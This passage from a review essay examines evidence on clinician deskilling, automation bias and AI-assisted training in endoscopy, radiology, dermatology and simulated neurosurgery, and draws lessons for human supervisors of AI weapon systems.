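| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The inexperienced endoscopists clearly found more while they had AI. Afterwards, their detection rate was 36.3%, still higher than at the start, but the odds ratio, which allows for differences between endoscopists, shows practically no change. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in this last phase, so the 36.3% mostly describes the other four.

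AI could have slowed the inexperienced group's learning somewhat without the study detecting it, since there was no comparison group of trainees working without AI. On average, about 17 months passed between the group's first and last phases, and people at that stage of their careers might be expected to improve in that time. Their patients in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely, and the odds ratio of 1.03 does not adjust for this.

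The experienced group is the better comparison with Poland. Its odds ratio of 0.93 is much closer to 1 than the Polish 0.69, which lies outside the Norwegian confidence interval. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. But the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.76, the low end of the Norwegian interval, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the Norwegian data are compatible with a loss of up to about five percentage points.

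Dividing 0.93 by 0.69 gives 1.35, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.86. Because the interval includes 1, the gap between the studies could be due to chance. Two studies can seem to disagree more than they do when only one has a significant result.

The studies also used different measures, which makes them harder to compare. The Norwegian count included polyps that were not adenomas and left out any smaller than 5 millimeters, and the endoscopists estimated the sizes themselves. If the Polish endoscopists were mainly overlooking tiny adenomas, which would fit the unchanged number of advanced ones, the Norwegian count could have missed the same decline, though such a decline would matter less to patients.

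### A temporary change in behavior

Pedersen and colleagues propose that timing explains the difference. When researchers measured unassisted work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A habit of relying on the boxes might carry over from a day with AI to the next day without it, then disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish drop would reflect reduced effort, which can recover quickly, rather than lost ability.

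Osmani's main doubt about the Polish study was whether clinicians with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also describe a change in effort more than a loss of knowledge. They suggest that people who regularly work with AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it.

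The best evidence for such a habit comes from an experiment on eye movements. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, about half of them experienced. Everyone watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the AI's boxes and once without. They pressed a button when they saw a polyp, while eye-tracking glasses recorded their gaze.

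People moved their eyes less with the boxes on the screen. The median distance their gaze traveled fell from 249 to 233 centimeters, and in videos with no polyp it fell from 369 to 330. Troya and colleagues think people were waiting for a box to appear instead of searching the whole picture. This might be efficient, but it could lead them to miss a polyp that the software also misses.

Participants gained little in return. The software marked a polyp after a median of 1.2 seconds, but participants took about 2.9 seconds to react with or without its help. Typically, they found 16 of the 17 polyps either way, and they mistook normal lining for a polyp six times with AI and four times without it. The videos were short and participants could not steer the camera, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real examination.

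In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite this experiment as a sign that endoscopists start looking for AI markings instead of polyps. But Troya and colleagues measured how people search while the boxes are available. The explanation for the Polish drop depends on the narrower search continuing the next day, when the AI is off, and nobody has shown that it does.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, interpret the change as *skill reallocation*. Endoscopists who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may put more of their attention into exposing the whole lining and judging what they find. This would amount to reskilling. The Polish data give no sign of it, since no measure of detection improved to make up for the lower ADR, but the study did not measure how well endoscopists exposed the lining.

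The Japanese study suggests that timing does not explain everything. As in Poland, its endoscopists kept using AI while researchers measured their unassisted work, but their performance did not fall. They may have become less careful at first and recovered over the three years. The Polish result may also have come from a change in patients, in which case there is no difference between the two groups of endoscopists to explain.

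The Norwegian study may not have been a good test of whether relying on AI erodes skill either. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than they had before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were unenthusiastic about the software, and some found its sound disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it, so their steady performance is weak evidence of what happens to people who rely on it. Researchers could test the explanation by randomly assigning endoscopists who use AI regularly either to continue or to stop, and measuring everyone's unassisted work in the first week and again some months later.

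A temporary drop would still be dangerous for weapon supervisors. A crew's performance might recover after several months without its system, but if the system failed during a shift, the crew would have to identify targets unaided straight away, much as the Polish endoscopists had to work on days when the AI was off.

### What endoscopists now advise

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy responded to these concerns with a training curriculum, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025). Yuichi Mori, who led the work, is also an author of the Polish and Norwegian studies and of the Japanese conference abstract, so the different results come partly from the same researchers.

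At least 90% of the experts consulted supported each of the curriculum's six statements. Endoscopists should be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, understand the basic concepts behind it, and have practical training with approved systems. They should know about biases such as automation bias (following the software even when other evidence shows it is wrong) and *algorithm aversion* (ignoring the software even when it is right, after seeing it make a mistake). They should not rely on AI alone for a decision. Clinics should also monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after they introduce AI.

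These statements are expert opinion, because the society found no prospective studies to base them on. Mori and colleagues write that a clinic may consider withdrawing AI if the software has unwanted effects, and that the clinic may need a period without AI to see clearly how it has affected endoscopists. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI off. Siddique advises high performers to spend some time practicing without AI.

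The curriculum does not specify whether trainees should use AI from the first day or only once they can find polyps on their own. Mori and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend either. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, which is some encouragement for an early start. But they compared only six endoscopists and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in talent or teaching.

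Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have regular sessions without AI. They worry that trainees who always see the AI's boxes may never learn to search as the best endoscopists do. They also recommend specific teaching on sessile serrated lesions, growths that can become cancerous but look different from ordinary adenomas. The Polish study did not count these lesions in its adenoma detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

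Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In *Reply to Lei et al* (2026), Mori, Kopylov and colleagues compare AI to calculators, which may have weakened people's arithmetic but freed them for harder problems. They make an exception for life-critical skills such as resuscitation, which they want clinicians to preserve through simulation and other training. An endoscopist whose AI fails can usually continue the examination unaided or arrange another one, but a weapon supervisor who fails to stop a mistaken attack cannot make the decision again. The ability to make that decision unaided is therefore also worth preserving.

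## Radiologists and dermatologists: who gains from AI and who follows its errors

The colonoscopy studies measured what endoscopists found with the AI off, while research on radiologists and dermatologists mostly measures how well doctors perform with AI assistance. Doctors interpret some images alone and others with AI output, and researchers compare the results. The comparison shows who can use AI well and who can correct it when it is wrong, but not whether anyone has lost a skill.

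A weapon supervisor needs the same abilities. A supervisor looking at a radar track that the system has labeled hostile is in a similar position to a radiologist, who may only have to accept or reject the machine's judgment about an image. An endoscopist working with AI, by contrast, still has to steer the camera and search the colon.

### Chest X-rays

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied radiologists working with an AI that does outperform most of them. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients and estimate how likely each patient was to have various conditions. Some X-rays came with the patient's clinical history,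 some with the AI's estimates, some with both and some with neither. The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays but never received the histories. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. It did narrow the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they had not ignored it. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

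Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's estimates helped when they put the probability of a condition near zero, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when they gave an intermediate probability, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would not, on average, do worse for having more of it. To find out where the radiologists went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their answers to a formula:

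log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient does not. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the AI gives that estimate for patients with the condition to how often it does so for patients without it. An ideal reader would have b = d = 1 and count only what the AI adds to what the reader has already seen. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

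Automation neglect alone would still have left radiologists better off, because adjusting an estimate too little in the right direction still brings it closer to the truth. The harm came from treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it was based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Based on the same shadow, the AI gives an estimate that is four times as common for sick patients as for healthy ones. If this were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. But the radiologist has already allowed for the shadow, so the answer should stay at 20%. A radiologist using the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found would say about 30%.

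Weapon supervisors could make the same mistake if their judgment and the system's classification are both based on one radar return. A supervisor who suspects that an aircraft is hostile, and then sees that the system has also classified it as hostile, may be counting the same evidence twice.

### Which radiologists benefited

In an earlier analysis of data from the same experiment, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for the kind of radiologist who gains from AI. They compared 140 radiologists across 15 conditions, measuring error on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, the largest improvement for any radiologist was 1.4 points, and the largest increase in error was 1.3.

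Neither years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, nor prior use of AI tools reliably predicted which radiologists would gain from AI. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own did not reliably gain more, and those who were best without AI were mostly still best with it.

Earlier researchers often reported that weaker readers benefit most from AI, but Yu and colleagues show how regression to the mean can make this seem true when it is not. When they measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists seemed to gain a good deal. When they used separate X-rays, the relationship between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant.

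The AI's accuracy on the particular X-ray mattered much more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the experts' answer, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points. Fewer than 400 readings involved an estimate that far off, compared with about 176,000 in the accurate group, but they show that radiologists often failed to recognize even a very bad estimate.

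How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may predict how much they gain from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Martin in which those who judged it better gained more. If this holds for other work, an armed force choosing supervisors should test whether candidates know when they are likely to be wrong, and rely less on seniority.

These radiologists had seen fifty examples of the AI's output before they began, but they had not had months of working with it and learning from their mistakes. The AI's design dates from 2019, and it gave them only a probability, without marking the part of the X-ray that led to it. The results show how badly professionals can combine their judgment with a machine's at first, but not whether they can learn to do it better, which would be a form of reskilling.

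### Skin disease

In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues found that clinicians using AI diagnosed skin cancer more accurately than either clinicians or AI alone, according to the meta-analysis *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024). *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026) reports that the least experienced clinicians gained the most. Tschandl and colleagues also found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

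Newer studies with better AI have again found that less experienced clinicians gain more from it. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians classified images of pigmented skin lesions with and without a system called PanDerm. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with its help. The gain was 17% for the least competent clinicians, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) reports that a randomized trial by Han and colleagues, the first in this field to test AI in practice, also found a larger benefit for generalists.

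But these comparisons depend on how researchers measure a gain. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care doctors and other physicians. The doctors named up to three possible diseases, then saw the AI's suggestion and chose whether to use it. The figures below are for the eight main diseases.

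| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, first choice correct | 27% | 36% |
| Primary-care doctors, first choice correct | 13% | 22% |
| Dermatologists, correct disease anywhere on their list | 37% | 60% |
| Primary-care doctors, correct disease anywhere on their list | 17% | 47% |

Both groups' first choices became more accurate by nine percentage points. The primary-care doctors began at 13%, so their relative improvement was much larger, but the same number of additional patients would get the right diagnosis. The primary-care doctors gained more when a correct diagnosis anywhere on their list counted, though the AI's suggestion could give each doctor a fourth guess.

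Groh and colleagues also tested a version of the AI whose accuracy they artificially raised from 47% to 84% by correcting many of its mistakes. Primary-care doctors using it were four percentage points more accurate in their first-choice diagnosis than dermatologists working alone. With the ordinary version, they were still five points less accurate.

The AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. Without it, physicians were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With it, this gap widened by about five points among primary-care doctors but did not clearly widen among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may not know enough about how diseases look on dark skin to rule out the AI's suggestions.

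The same thing could happen with a weapon system that classified two types of vehicle equally well, if its supervisors knew one type much better than the other. Testing the system without its supervisors would not reveal this.

### Why the two fields disagree about experience

The results may differ partly because the researchers compared different kinds of groups. Yu divided radiologists at six years of experience, so people in both groups could do the job. Groh compared specialists with generalists, who may rarely have seen some of the diseases. A generalist who would never have thought of a rare skin lymphoma may recognize it once the AI names it. The radiologists already had a list of conditions to rate, so a probability from the AI was less likely to suggest one they hadn't considered.

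A weaker doctor also has more to gain from following an AI that is usually right. PanDerm alone was 81% accurate, while the clinicians averaged 69%. But the chest X-ray AI also outperformed most radiologists, and the weaker ones did not reliably gain more from it. The AI's greater accuracy therefore can't explain the whole difference.

Regression to the mean could exaggerate the benefit for weaker doctors in any study that sorts them by their scores on the same images. Groh avoided this by sorting participants by profession. But nobody has tested both fields with the same design, so the reasons for the difference are uncertain.

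Among supervisors who are all trained to identify aircraft, seniority probably doesn't predict well who will benefit from AI. A recruit with little training might improve much more when using it, but largely by accepting its correct answers.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

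| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that its newest radiologists were as good as its most senior ones. When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, though they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

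The drop in the table probably overstates the harm. The table compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with others that had wrong ones, not the same mammograms with and without advice, and correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. Real systems also make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers. But the frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, so the rarer errors in real work could be harder to catch.

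Experience offered more protection against AI errors in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, too few to establish that experts are immune.

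A machine can also mislead people by failing to mark something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye-tracking showed readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. A weapon supervisor might overlook civilians near a target because the system had not flagged them.

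The doctors in Groh's experiment were harder to mislead. When the AI was wrong, they replaced a correct first choice with its suggestion less than 2% of the time. But when all three of their diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the AI's wrong suggestion their first choice in 10% of cases and primary-care doctors in 14%. People seem to resist bad advice best when they already know the answer, which is a reason to preserve supervisors' ability to identify targets themselves.

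Groh's procedure may also have helped, because the doctors had to give their own diagnoses before they saw the AI's and learned the correct answer after every image. Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while they were deciding. Where there is time, a weapon system could require its supervisor to classify a track before it shows its own classification. But nobody has shown that the difference in procedure explains the difference in results, and the two experiments also used different tasks.

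Even the screen layout affected what Groh's doctors did. One button made the AI's suggestion the doctor's first choice. When it was at the bottom of three options instead of the top, doctors pressed it nine percentage points less often, and dermatologists' first choices with the AI were 12 points less accurate as a result. The designer of a weapon supervisor's screen could likewise unintentionally make the supervisor more or less likely to stop an attack.

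### Training in AI literacy

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three cases.

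About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly less well despite having taken the course. The trial does not show that such training is useless, because it had no comparison group of untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. An army therefore could not solve the problem simply by having an officer pass on the machine's recommendation.

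According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Thomas Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each of the machine's answers, teaching them how it reaches those answers, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The chest X-ray experiment gives some reason to doubt the first suggestion, because the radiologists in it saw probabilities and still combined them badly with their own judgment.

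Some evidence also suggests that doctors do not simply copy a machine in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that assisted with consultations. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used it from those of other doctors. However, the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or already agreed with it. The trial also did not show whether they would have caught a serious error.

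### What people add when the machine is better

Doctors and AI working together have had their largest success in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, so that most needed only one radiologist.

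*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which can include ones that radiologists missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

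MASAI provides much stronger evidence than the simulated-error experiments that AI can improve real medical work, at least while it is in use. But because MASAI compared two complete procedures, it does not show how much the radiologists in the AI group contributed, or how well they would later read without AI.

In other tasks, adding a person to the machine has brought little or no benefit. Clinicians using PanDerm were 80% accurate, and PanDerm alone was 81%. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex cases and ordinary reference materials, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or rejected answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the researchers did not test either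 explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that some later trials have found modest improvements.

Machines have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and a very accurate machine is difficult to supervise. Suppose a machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and its supervisor corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but mistakenly overrules a share *f* of its right ones. Together they are right in a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c of cases, which is better than the machine alone only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a).

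| Machine's accuracy | How many times likelier the supervisor must be to correct a wrong answer than to overrule a right one | Accuracy with a supervisor who corrects 50% of wrong answers and overrules 5% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 86% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.6% |

The same supervisor makes the weakest machine much more accurate and the best one less accurate. But accuracy is a poor measure for weapons because it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the system proposes 100 attacks and 99 are justified. On average, this supervisor would stop about five of the justified attacks, and would stop the unjustified one about half the time. Supervision would still be worthwhile if an unjustified attack were more than about ten times as bad as wrongly stopping a justified one. An officer might accept that trade when deciding whether to strike a building, but not when missiles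 are approaching a ship.

People can also contribute information that the machine lacks. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment became more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not use. A statistical formula that combined their unaided estimates with the AI's, weighting each correctly, would also have been slightly more accurate than the AI alone. A weapon supervisor may know from a radio call that a convoy is carrying refugees, which a system that uses only radar and camera images could not detect.

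Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how a hospital should divide the work if radiologists went on combining evidence as badly as they did in the experiment. The AI alone would handle the cases in which it was confident, and radiologists would read many of the others without seeing its estimate. Only a few cases would go to a radiologist and the AI together. If missing a disease did enough harm, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases.

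An air defense crew organized in this way would identify the doubtful aircraft without seeing the machine's answer, so it would neither follow the machine's mistakes nor count the same evidence twice. But the machine would engage the clear targets without anyone approving each one, which many people would reject even if it made few errors. The crew would also face the problem Bainbridge described, of deciding the hard cases without practice on the easy ones.

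## When AI feedback leaves clinicians better on their own

The radiologists and dermatologists who did better with AI could see its answers while researchers tested them, so they may have learned from the answers or simply copied them. Only a later test without the AI can show upskilling, and some studies of upskilling leave that test out. The studies that include it mostly involve students, and the AI in them comments on the student's own work or supplies a lesson that a teacher passes on.

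### Eight radiology residents

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third, to score lung damage on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They rated each of six lung regions from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 18. The local hospital already had an AI that did this more accurately than its average radiologist. Each resident read 50 X-rays alone, 50 with the AI's scores available at the press of a button, and 50 with the scores on the screen from the start.

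The residents pressed the button for 70% of the X-rays when they had it. Their scores were closer to the consensus of five experienced radiologists in both AI conditions than when they worked alone. Their agreement with one another also rose, from 0.665 alone to 0.788 with the button and 0.813 with the scores always visible, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Differences between the three sets of X-rays probably don't explain the improvement, because the five radiologists had found the sets used with AI slightly harder.

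Savardi and colleagues call these gains upskilling, but they did not retest the residents without the AI, so the gains are in assisted performance. Agreement among the eight residents would also rise if they all copied the AI. A fourth set of X-rays, read unaided at the end, would have shown whether the residents had learned anything. A second group that read every set unaided would have shown how much residents could learn from practice alone.

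The study measured resistance to deskilling by whether residents followed the AI's mistakes. When the AI's total was off by two to three points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. Beyond three points, their errors leveled off, averaging 2.88 points with the button and 2.75 with the scores always visible. The residents evidently noticed when the AI was badly wrong, which is encouraging. But this is a test of automation bias, and a resident could pass it while slowly losing the ability to score an X-ray alone.

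Reviewers sometimes make a similar leap, treating better performance with AI as evidence of learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (2025), a review of research on AI in training, describes an experiment in which trainees reading brain scans reached the correct diagnosis 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it. The review takes this as a sign of the AI's educational potential, but the result shows only that the trainees were more accurate while they had the AI's help.

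### What students learned about images

Doctors often misdiagnose pigmented actinic keratoses, patches of sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer. AI does much better. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tried to find out why by mapping which parts of each photograph most influenced a neural network's answer. When the network predicted an actinic keratosis, it relied more on the skin around the patch than it did for other diagnoses.

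This makes medical sense, because years of sun cause these growths and also damage the skin around them. *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, an article about the study, suggests that doctors look at the growth and miss the clue in the surrounding skin because people see only what they need for a quick decision.

The researchers then taught the clue to 189 fourth-year medical students in Vienna who had no experience of detecting skin cancer. The students diagnosed 25 images without AI after a 30-minute introductory lecture, then were tested again, still without AI, after learning to look for sun damage in the background. They correctly identified 47.3% of the actinic keratoses the second time, up from 32.5%, and their accuracy across all diagnoses rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

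Nearly all of the improvement came from actinic keratoses, which appeared in six of the 25 images. A gain of 14.8 percentage points on those six would raise the overall score by about 3.6 points. Taking the test twice would probably have raised scores on every kind of growth, so the students seem to have learned the particular thing they were taught, without getting worse at the other diagnoses. They still missed more than half of the actinic keratoses, though, and a test in a lecture hall does not show what they would notice in a clinic a year later.

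The AI supplied only the clue in this case. People worked out what it meant, checked that it made sense and taught it. They needed to check because a network can also rely on a background that has nothing to do with the disease, for instance if most photographs of that disease came from the same clinic. An armed force could study its target-recognition system in the same way and teach its crews any clue that proved genuine, which they could still use when the system was down.

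Students have also practiced with AI directly, with mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes one study in which medical students became better at finding hip fractures after training with AI, especially those who started with low scores. In another study, students who trained with AI to read chest X-rays did no better than a comparison group. The chest X-ray students practiced on only 15 cases, compared with 100 for the hip-fracture students, and their AI was less accurate because it had to look for many different problems.

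*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026), another review, reports a randomized study of 12 residents who were learning to rate breast ultrasound images. After the training, the average score was 52 for residents who had learned with AI, 54 for those who had learned from an expert, and 38 for those who had studied by themselves. The AI seems to have been nearly as useful as the expert, but each group had only about four residents.

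### AI tutors in simulated brain surgery

A neurosurgery laboratory at McGill University in Montreal has run several randomized trials of AI as a tutor. In these trials, medical students remove a virtual brain tumor with a suction instrument in one hand and forceps in the other, trying to minimize bleeding and damage to healthy tissue. The simulator records their movements so that software can compare them with those of experienced surgeons.

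In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) had 70 students perform five short practice operations and then a longer, more realistic one. After each practice operation, some students received feedback from an AI tutor, some from a senior neurosurgery resident who had watched remotely, and the rest received none.

The AI tutor assessed bleeding, the force applied with the forceps, the forceps' acceleration, and the distance between the instrument tips. It told students which of these needed work and showed them videos of good and bad technique. They had to meet its standards for bleeding and force before it taught them about movement. A different AI from the same laboratory scored every operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

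| | AI tutor | Remote instructor | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score, first practice operation | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
| AI's score, last practice operation | 0.14 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| Experts' rating of the realistic operation, out of 7 | 4.63 | 4.40 | 3.86 |

The tutor gave no help during an operation, so all these scores measure unassisted performance. By the AI's score, the students it tutored improved a lot and the others did not improve. The experts, who watched recordings without knowing how each student had trained, found no significant difference between students taught by the AI and those taught by instructors.

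Each scoring method may have favored one group. The AI's score combined 16 measures, including the four that the tutor taught, and the instructors did not know what these were. The experts' rating form covered the skills that the instructors had taught. The AI tutor's students did about as well on that form as the instructors' students, a good result for the tutor, but the claim that it taught better than people depends on the laboratory's own AI score. The instructors also had to follow a script and, because of the pandemic, teach remotely.

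The experts' ratings also provide some evidence of upskilling that does not depend on the AI's score. The experts rated the AI tutor's students significantly higher than students without feedback for handling tissue carefully and moving economically. The difference in overall ratings of the operation fell just short of statistical significance.

Students also changed in ways nobody had planned. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) reexamined recordings of the AI tutor's students and of students without feedback. Of 180 measures, they found 52 that the tutor had not taught and that changed only among its students. Some changes were good. The tutor's students damaged less healthy tissue by the end, reaching the level of 14 practicing neurosurgeons, while students without feedback damaged more than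 when they began.

But the tutor's students also moved their dominant hand more slowly than the surgeons did, although the tutor had only told them to control the other one. They removed the tumor more slowly than untaught students, by nearly a third of the surgeons' average speed. The study tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, so about nine would seem to change by chance, and some of the 52 changes may not be real. The experts had also rated these students' movements as more economical, so the slowness may be less of a problem than it looks.

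A tutor for weapon supervisors could have similar side effects. For example, if it corrected only mistaken approvals, trainees might become slow to approve justified engagements, which would be dangerous when missiles are approaching.

### A human teacher with the AI's data

The laboratory next built a tutor that speaks to students while they operate. Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Instruction in Comparison to Human Expert Instruction*, compared the tutor with human teaching by randomly assigning 98 students to three kinds of feedback. A later paper from the laboratory describes what appears to be the same trial. Students learned more from the AI than from instructors who could not see its data, but the groups did not differ significantly on the realistic operation.

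Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, then gave the AI's data to human teachers. The system signaled an error whenever a student stayed too far from the surgeons' standard for more than a second. The AI told one group of students what to correct. A neurosurgery resident read the AI's exact words to a second group. For a third group, a resident saw the same alerts but explained the problem in his or her own way. The students did six practice operations, with feedback during all but the first and last. They then performed the realistic operation, again without feedback.

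On the realistic operation, the 28 students whose teacher spoke freely averaged −0.14 on the AI's scale. Those whose teacher read out the AI's words averaged −0.32, and those taught by the AI alone averaged −0.35. The first group did significantly better than each of the others, though its lead over the students who heard the AI's words from a person was barely significant. All three averages were still on the novice side.

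The sixth practice operation was a stricter test of learning because it repeated the earlier task without help. The groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, although the students whose teacher had spoken freely still scored better on bleeding and injury risk. Giglio and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have hidden a difference, but the students were presumably at least as tired during the realistic operation, when the difference reappeared. Part of the freely taught group's earlier lead may have been assisted performance, the result of having a good coach beside them.

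The effect of the method is also hard to separate from that of the teacher. One resident taught everyone in the most successful group, while two others read out the AI's words, so the first may have been a better teacher. Students in the most successful group also found the task more demanding than students taught by the AI did, and reported more frustration and similar feelings. If the result holds up, an armed force that used AI to train weapon supervisors would do well to give the AI's data to instructors and let them decide what to say.

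### Feedback after an attempt, or the answer first

In the McGill trials, students had to act before they got any help. Acting first makes learners use what they know and reveals gaps in their knowledge. If the feedback comes quickly, they still remember why they acted as they did, and if it is specific, they know what to change on the next attempt. A student who hears that the instruments are too far apart can move them closer together, but one who sees only a low score may not know where to begin.

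In the 2022 trial, students who practiced without feedback got practically the same score from the AI at the end as at the start. One likely reason is that beginners don't know when they are doing badly. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students who took histories from virtual patients and examined them. Between 95% and 98% overestimated how well they had done.

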